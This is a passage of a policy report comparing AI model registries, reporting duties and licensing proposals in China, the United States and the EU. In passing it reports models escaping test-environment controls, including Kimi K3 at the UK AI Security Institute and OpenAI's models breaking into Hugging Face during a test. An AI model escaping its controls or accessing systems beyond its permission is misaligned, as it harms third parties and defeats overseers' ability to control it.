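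The staff and the tests would be harder to replace. Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political content and social issues. Learning to recognise a forbidden slogan doesn't prepare people to judge whether an agent could take over a hospital's network. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters that China is behind the United States in evaluating catastrophic risks and that its safety work is much newer. The CAC could hire specialists or send models to laboratories that have them, as it may already do for content. This would take money and time, but the October guidelines suggest that the political will exists.

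Kimi K3 shows how much the two kinds of review differ. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that the model avoided its question about the events of 4 June 1989, which is the result the filing's test is supposed to produce. In August the same model got past the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Chinese officials may have run similar tests in private, but the public evidence of this behaviour came from the British institute, after the model was already available to download.

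Even a better test would come too late for some risks, because companies only have to file once they offer a public service. Zhao notes that regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service, which lets them look back at how the model was developed. But the generative AI rules give them no comparable right while a model is still in training. To fix this, the CAC or the State Council would have to write a new duty, because adding questions to the form would not be enough.

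Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the present rules. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. If Zhipu succeeded, the events that TC260 worries about would happen on the company's own computers, and the generative AI measures would not require it to file anything until it wanted to offer the model to the public.

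## Proposals for a national registry of large models in the United States

In July 2023, the same month Chinese agencies issued their final measures on generative AI, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that the United States and other countries set up their own registries. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the proposal. Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They argued that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose about large models, and that even developers could only guess what their competitors were building.

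The registry would cover models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but they would not hand over the model or the data files. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could keep these descriptions confidential. According to the proposal, existing laws, such as export control laws, might let an agency begin before Congress passed anything new.

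They presented this as a step short of licensing because a developer would have to describe its model but not meet any standard. They argued that existing laws already banned many of the worst uses, and that nobody yet knew enough about what the models could do to write good requirements. But they also called registration "an important foundational step" towards licences, for example for models that help to manage the power grid.

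The government could still keep a model off the market. The proposal would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures could lose its registration and have to withdraw the model. A developer could launch a dangerous model if it described the model honestly, but officials would judge whether the description was adequate, and Hadfield and colleagues mention no deadline or right of appeal.

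### The detailed design of 2024

Hadfield returned to the idea a year later with three co-authors. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, suggest that a developer should register a model if it meets any one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those the model uses on average for each token;
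- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier.

The high-risk fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that copies or improves itself. The numbers are meant to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 but include the next generation.

An entry would give the developer's contact details, the model's size, the computing power used in training and a general description of its architecture. It would also cover which parts of the model are public, how the developer protects the weights, what the model is for and how the developer monitors it after launch. McKernon and colleagues would ask only for the amount and types of training data, which is less than China's algorithm registry requires, because they expect developers to strongly resist disclosing their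 sources.

Developers would also report the results of any safety tests they had run. The registry would not require particular tests because, according to the proposal, the science of evaluation was too immature in 2024. A developer that had not run any tests would therefore have no results to report.

The proposal relies mainly on developers' customers to enforce registration. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered, using a public search page or a digital certificate from the registry's administrators, and could be fined if they didn't. Developers that failed to register could also be fined, possibly a percentage of their annual turnover. Apart from the search page, the registry would be confidential.

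### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The United States came closest to a national registry of large models under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model could meet the definition even if safeguards stopped users from using its dangerous abilities.

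Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

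Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law (Mercatus Center) that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure against attack (Federal Register, 2024).

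The bureau had already sent a compulsory survey to developers in January 2024. Under the proposed rule, companies would send a notice every quarter if they planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. Officials would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and require a total of 5,000 working hours a year. The rule would have let the government record a model and demand documents, but not test, delay or withdraw the model.

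President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as a note in the U.S. Code records. This removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. More than sixteen months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but the disclosure is now voluntary. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it concerns covered frontier models before their public release. The signed order gives the government less time to assess each model than the 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

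Registration duties now in European and US state law, which require notice but not permission, have different triggers.

### One model that never reaches the public

Suppose an American company uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model on 40 trillion tokens of text. The model has 3 trillion parameters, of which 600 billion are active. The company first fine-tunes it to follow instructions better, using another 10^25 operations. It then fine-tunes the model to find software flaws, using only 2 × 10^24 operations, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Only the company's engineers ever use the model.

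The 2024 proposal would require a developer to register a model only before giving the public access to it, so the registry would have no entry at any of these points. The table shows what the entry would contain if the company released each version to the public.

| Field | After training | After the first fine-tuning | After the second fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version name | Recorded | New name added | New name added |
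| Parameters | 3 trillion, 600 billion active | No new filing | Filed again, unchanged |
| Training operations | 1.5 × 10^26 | No new filing, though the total is now 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.62 × 10^26 |
| Training data | 40 trillion tokens, text | No new filing | New total |
| Test results | Any tests the company ran, including 30% on hacking | No new filing | 60% on hacking |
| Main purpose | General assistant | No new filing | Finding software flaws |
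| Protection of the weights | Described | No new filing | Described again |

The first fine-tuning adds only a name because the proposal would let developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeds the family's most capable member by about 20 per cent in size, computing power, data or a dangerous ability. Here the computing power rises by 7 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent error allowed in reported figures. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

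The second fine-tuning uses even less computing power but matters far more. It requires a full submission only because the model's score on a hacking test doubled, and McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist. If officials did not accept the company's test, they would see only another name added to an existing model family.

The Commerce Department's rule would have covered the original model even though it stayed inside the company. If the company planned to start training in August, it would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April. It is less clear whether the company would have had to report the fine-tuning runs. The bureau counted fine-tuning as training, but each run was far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bureau suggested in its explanation of the rule that companies would have to report any changes to their earlier answers, but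 the rule itself only required them to affirm each quarter that they had no new activity above the threshold. The company might therefore never have had to report the jump in hacking ability.

The 2023 proposal would probably cover the model too, because it was meant to identify who was training large models and did not tie the duty to register to public release. The 2024 proposal sets the later date because information filed early is less reliable and many experimental models are never released. It acknowledges that a model can do harm before launch, for instance by escaping control during testing, and says governments should gain some insight into development in the long term. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, it is harder to justify waiting for that insight.

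### Leaks, outdated thresholds and the path to licensing

A registry of the most advanced models would be an obvious target for spies and competitors. McKernon and colleagues propose collecting less information: developers would leave out the location of their data centres and describe their models' architecture too generally for anyone to copy it. They also want strong security, but they acknowledge that governments have failed to protect sensitive data before. In 2015, hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Keeping the most valuable secrets out of the registry is therefore the better of the two protections.

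Compute thresholds go out of date because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. The paper cites estimates that the amount needed halves every eight or nine months. If it halved every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. By the estimates cited earlier, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations and would fall below the main threshold. The models could still qualify under the lower threshold of 10^23 if someone showed that they made cyberattacks easier.

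The authors want officials to keep revising the numbers and to replace them with tests of models' abilities when good ones exist. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models, which would avoid much of the problem. Officials would not have to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as new, and a duty on the company could cover models it uses only internally. Officials would still need a way to decide which companies were large enough to regulate.

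The objection that registration leads to licensing is the hardest to answer, because McKernon and colleagues partly agree with it. They deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that governments should add rules only when evidence shows a need. But they also list licensing, limits on who may use a model and compulsory off-switches among the measures the registry could support. They propose no legal barrier to adding these measures and instead hope that later officials will wait for evidence.

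China's experience suggests that the certificate in the 2024 proposal could become a veto. It would have the same commercial value as the filing number that gave the CAC its veto, and the proposal sets no deadline for issuing it and lists no grounds for refusal. The Commerce Department's rule was safer in this respect because, although officials could repeatedly send back an incomplete answer, much as the CAC does, the company could launch its model in the meantime.

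### What the authors say they drew on

Hadfield and colleagues compare their proposed registry with those for companies, securities brokers, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. They contrast it with the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put details of models in a public database. They do not mention China.

McKernon and colleagues discuss China in a short survey of existing registries. They outline its ten-day filing requirement, which they say serves mainly to manage AI's effects on public opinion. They consider the Chinese, European and American efforts a possible foundation, but think all of them collect too little information. They do not mention the CAC's practice of testing chatbots before launch, although it was well established by then.

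McKernon also contributed to an earlier review, Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries*. It calls China's registry the earliest and most comprehensive, but describes it as "first and foremost" a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agendas.

The authors could easily have known more about the Chinese system. In December 2022, when Cuéllar was its president, the Carnegie Endowment published Sheehan and Du's study of the registry and its lessons for policymakers elsewhere. The 2024 authors cite that study and thank Scott Singer, the specialist in Chinese AI policy, for his comments. They therefore knew of the Chinese registry by 2024, but this does not show that they copied any part of it.

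The proposal cites mostly American sources for its main design choices. Its thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations follow Biden's executive order, and its grouping of models into families follows the FDA's treatment of similar medicines. The rule closest to Chinese practice would require customers to check a model's registration, as Chinese app stores do. The proposal justifies this rule by comparing it to banks verifying their customers' identities and employers checking whether new staff may work in the United States.

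## European and US state laws that require notice but not permission

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to report to officials, though the United States has no national registry of such models. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that complies with all four laws can release a model without prior approval, but the EU law, unlike the other three, lets officials take it off the market afterwards.

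### What developers owe the European Commission

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model's impact equivalent.

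Article 52, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers have to reserve computing power long before they use it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The notice can therefore be due months before launch. A developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, but only if it learns that the model exists.

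Every developer of a general-purpose model must also prepare technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists as adversarial testing, reducing risk, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. Most of the documentation stays with the developer until officials ask for it.

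Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that a developer must evaluate a model with systemic risk before first placing it on the market, but may use its own staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that outside experts must test very capable models. Either way, the developer doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the results.

Article 71 of the Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The database does not cover general-purpose models, so if a supplier builds a high-risk system on one, the entry describes the system. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, without the developers' confidential information.

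### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, usually demands documents first and can evaluate the model itself if they are insufficient. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

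The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he probably saw the requests. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

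In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the models that had broken out of their test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A duty to report incidents also doesn't help much with the ones a company hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

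The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not yet announced any formal step, though some outlets had already reported that an investigation was open.

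None of these rules requires approval before launch. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if it can, the Act doesn't make the developer wait for the evaluation. A developer that sends its notice and hears nothing breaks no rule by launching. The Commission can block the model only later, and only if it identifies a breach or a serious risk, whereas China's internet regulator can hold up a launch just by leaving the filing open.

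The Commission could still gain an informal veto if developers began waiting for the AI Office to signal approval before they launch. Mätzler describes the Office's supervision before August as very cooperative, and such contact can lead developers to make a habit of asking first. But the requests reported so far concern documents and past incidents, not upcoming launches.

### New York's register of companies

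Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the changes in March 2026.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A startup that has raised billions but has little revenue could train a leading model and would only have to publish a short report at launch, report serious incidents and refrain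 from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The amendment also narrowed the law's coverage of smaller models. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the December version covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the abilities of a larger one. The final text no longer mentions distillation, so a small model with much of a frontier model's skill may fall outside the law.

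Large developers must register with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to register through it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The registration statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but includes no information about any model. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change or it transfers ownership of the model.

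Other duties concern safety more directly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to deploy a model. Every three months it must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. By the time it launches a new model, it must publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

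The RAISE Act, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This resembles a licensing rule, but the text lists no ground on which DIGIT could reject a statement and doesn't make the statement depend on an acknowledgement. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in this class. The attorney general can also sue over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a failure to follow the framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

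DIGIT has some discretion to ask for more. It decides what the statement must contain and may consider further reporting rules. It could also create difficulties for a company by repeatedly finding its statements incomplete, but it would have to do so in a hearing.

The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody has linked to any injury, probably meets neither condition. It could still qualify on a third ground, which OpenAI would be the first to judge, if the models deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way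 that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### California's law and the Illinois audit

California's SB 53 came first and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require companies to register.

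California's legislature has considered separate bills on who may audit AI. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints about them. SB 813, as first drafted that year, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Both bills would let the state control entry to the auditing business but leave developers free to release their models.

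Illinois has gone furthest on auditing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, engrossed version) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to stay on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

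The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework sets a weak standard for a model's cyberattack skills, a company can meet it, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. But an auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it promised to run, which officials could not do by reading its website.

| Law | What triggers it | What officials receive | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
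|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice of the model, reports of serious incidents, documents on request | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Company statement, incidents within 72 hours, internal-use summaries | DIGIT | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
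| California, SB 53 | As in New York | Incidents within 15 days, internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | Company statement, incidents within 72 hours, internal-use summaries, redacted audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency; the attorney general also receives incidents and audits | As in New York |

### What four authorities know on release day

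Suppose a privately owned Californian company has revenue of $2 billion in 2027. That September it starts training a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers begin using the model in December. On 1 March 2028 the company releases it to customers in Europe and across the United States, through an app and an API. Suppose also that none of the four laws has changed by then.

- In Brussels, the AI Office has known about the model since September, because the training plan showed that it would pass 10^25 operations. It has the notice and the evidence on computing power, and can ask for the technical documentation. If the company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it has also promised the AI Office a safety report at about the time of release.
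- In Albany, DIGIT has the names of the company, its larger owners and its contacts. It may also have read about the model in a quarterly summary, if the company assessed the risk of letting its engineers use it.
- In Sacramento, the Office of Emergency Services may have a similar summary, but it has no registration statement.
- In Springfield, the emergency management agency has its own copy of the ownership details and perhaps a summary. It probably has no audit report yet, since the duty to hire an auditor began only in January.

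The company publishes its transparency report that morning, and officials in all three states can read it when the public can. The four authorities may not have used the model. In China, the CAC would have had test accounts for months and asked for changes to its answers, though it might know less than Brussels about catastrophic risk.

Suppose the report shows that the model can break into a hospital's network when its safeguards are off. The company would still be allowed to launch it. State officials could penalise the company if it broke its own framework or misled the public, but the New York and Illinois texts give them no power to withdraw the model. A first penalty of $1 million would be 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. The Commission could demand stronger safeguards or a withdrawal, and could fine the company up to $60 million, but customers would already have the model while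 the Commission decided whether to act.

### Internal use, open weights and updates

New York and Illinois register companies, the EU registers models, and the CAC's generative AI filing covers services offered to the public, so regulators see different things under each system.

The state laws cover internal use best, because a company's duties extend to models it hasn't released. The quarterly summaries are the only regular reports on internal use that any of the laws require, although a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Failing to make one could still breach the company's framework, which must explain how it manages the risks of internal use.

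How the EU AI Act applies to unreleased models is unsettled. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Oddly, this would mean that a developer has no duty under the Act to prevent an escape until one has happened.

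The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks arising from a model's development. That requirement would mean little if the law covered nothing before launch. The duty to notify can also begin during training. Punto Informatico writes that the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

Both the European and US state approaches can cover models with open weights. Some EU exemptions for open-source developers don't extend to models with systemic risk. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing weights triggers the transparency report. Whether a model is covered depends more on the compute thresholds. The largest Chinese training runs, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, are above the EU threshold and far below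 the American ones. The developer of a downloadable Chinese model could therefore have to notify the European Commission without having to file anything in New York.

A register of companies is least informative about updates, because a developer can release ten models without changing its statement. Transparency reports partly make up for this, since a developer must issue a new one for a "substantially modified" version. But the developer decides which changes are substantial, by criteria in its own framework, and a small amount of fine-tuning that doubled a model's hacking skill might not count. In the EU, a developer notifies officials once, when a model crosses the threshold, and officials then rely on documentation that the developer must keep up to date.

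A regulator worried about catastrophic risk would need a list of companies, so that it knew whom to question about unreleased work, and a list of models, so that it could see what had changed.

### Cost, overlap and federal preemption

The most common complaint about the state laws is that they overlap. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's version another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. A company may have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. A company must renew its statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and both states charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

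Hochul replied that New York had built on California's framework to create a "unified benchmark". The laws' shared definitions support her claim, and a company can largely reuse one framework and one transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) similarly concludes that the three laws now amount to a de facto national standard. Developers can follow the shortest deadline everywhere. The costs fall mainly on companies with revenue above $500 million, so compliance is unlikely to determine which companies can afford to compete. The Illinois audit is the exception, since no other state yet requires one and its price will depend on how many firms are qualified to do it.

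Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a more serious threat. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the first version, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court or get Congress to legislate. New York and Illinois have gone ahead in the meantime.

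New York and Illinois have also prepared for federal rules. New York lets its office accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules more broadly, but only if they also required independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

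Critics who fear that registration leads to licensing can quote the laws' supporters. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, said that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action". In September 2026 Hochul was studying emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). So more duties are likely. But app stores and customers don't have to check a New York filing before they use a model, and that kind of check gave the CAC its veto. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. If legislators required cloud providers to consult that list, a late or disputed entry would hurt a company much more.

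### Product safety law and the companies' own policies

The AI Act takes its vocabulary and framework from European product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that framework, a manufacturer generally assesses its own product, places it on the market and answers to regulators who can order a recall. This is why the veto comes after release. The framework fits AI awkwardly because an AI model, unlike a toy, can change after release and might escape its developer's control during testing. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, eight months before Chinese agencies signed their rules on recommendation algorithms, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

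The US state laws have more recent origins. Their threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's executive order. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The states thus turned a company practice into a legal duty. Illinois largely followed California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

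New York's findings don't mention China, and most features of the four laws have closer precedents in Europe and the United States. But the company statements in New York and Illinois resemble the Chinese algorithm filing as the 2022 rules describe it. Both involve a form, a public list and a small fine for staying off the list. The resemblance doesn't extend to China's later practice, after officials began to test chatbots and withhold filing numbers.

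## Western proposals to license frontier models

American proposals to license AI developers are older than the state laws that only require notice. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would write safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and outside experts would check that developers met the standards. Altman wanted the rules to spare small companies and open-source projects.

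The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. An independent body would license companies that built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or used AI for sensitive purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and run programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework set conditions for a company's procedures rather than for any one model's results, and it included no pass mark, deadline or appeal.

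Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national registry the same month. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They therefore wanted safety standards, registration and reporting to government, and a way to enforce the standards. Developers would assess risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, base the decision to deploy on the results, and keep monitoring it after release. Governments could enforce the standards through licensing or by giving a supervisor the power to penalise developers. A licence could apply to deployment or, more intrusively, to development.

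### How drug approval produces evidence

At the May hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and leading historian of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

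A company with a new heart drug has little reason to pay for a large trial that might show the drug doesn't work. Since 1962, US law has given it a reason by requiring evidence from well-controlled studies before the drug can be sold. The company must also notify the FDA before it tests the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. A few dozen people usually take the drug in the first phase and a few hundred in the second. The third phase may involve several thousand, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment instead, so that researchers can compare the groups and isolate the drug's effect.

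A disclosure rule collects only what a company already knows, so it can't do this. The prospect of refusal also leads drug companies to abandon weak candidates early, and doctors can prescribe an approved drug without repeating the trials.

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work:

- **A fixed product.** A pill has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy. A model changes when its developer fine-tunes it or gives it new tools.
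- **Measurable harms.** A trial can show that a drug injures three patients in a thousand. For the worst AI harms, nobody can assign reliable probabilities, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty.
- **Contained harms.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it. A model can hurt people who have never used it, and the harm can spread.
- **One responsible company.** A drug has a manufacturer, whereas developers, cloud providers, app makers and users all affect what a model does.

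The third difference applies to testing as well as to the finished product. Volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk to themselves, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the evaluation during which OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The FDA's 30-day review before human trials may therefore be a better precedent for frontier AI than its decision on whether a drug can be sold. Neither the 2025 Senate bill nor the two 2026 House bills discussed below would require permission to test a model.

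Slow review is another problem. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. A seven-year review ending in 2026 would have covered a model from 2019, when OpenAI's best was GPT-2. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. They expect better tests, and experience with lighter rules, to solve some of these problems.

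### The Senate bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, the Energy Department would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without meeting these duties would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing open weights would count as deployment.

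The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that it would prohibit deployment until a model met such criteria. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated could apparently launch the model no matter how serious the reported risks were.

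The department might still be able to delay a launch, because the bill doesn't define taking part in the programme or set a deadline for the tests. China's filing requirement also became a veto through an undefined duty with no deadline. If officials decided that a developer had to wait for its report, the developer would have to rely on general administrative law, because the bill provides no appeal.

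The sponsors mainly wanted evidence for later legislation. The department would have to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. It would also prepare options as drastic as nationalisation in case superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no Senate action after the bill went to committee.

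### Two companies' plans

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans about a week apart. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would build on the state laws and make CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluator in this plan could not block a deployment, and that most of what the system needs does not yet exist.

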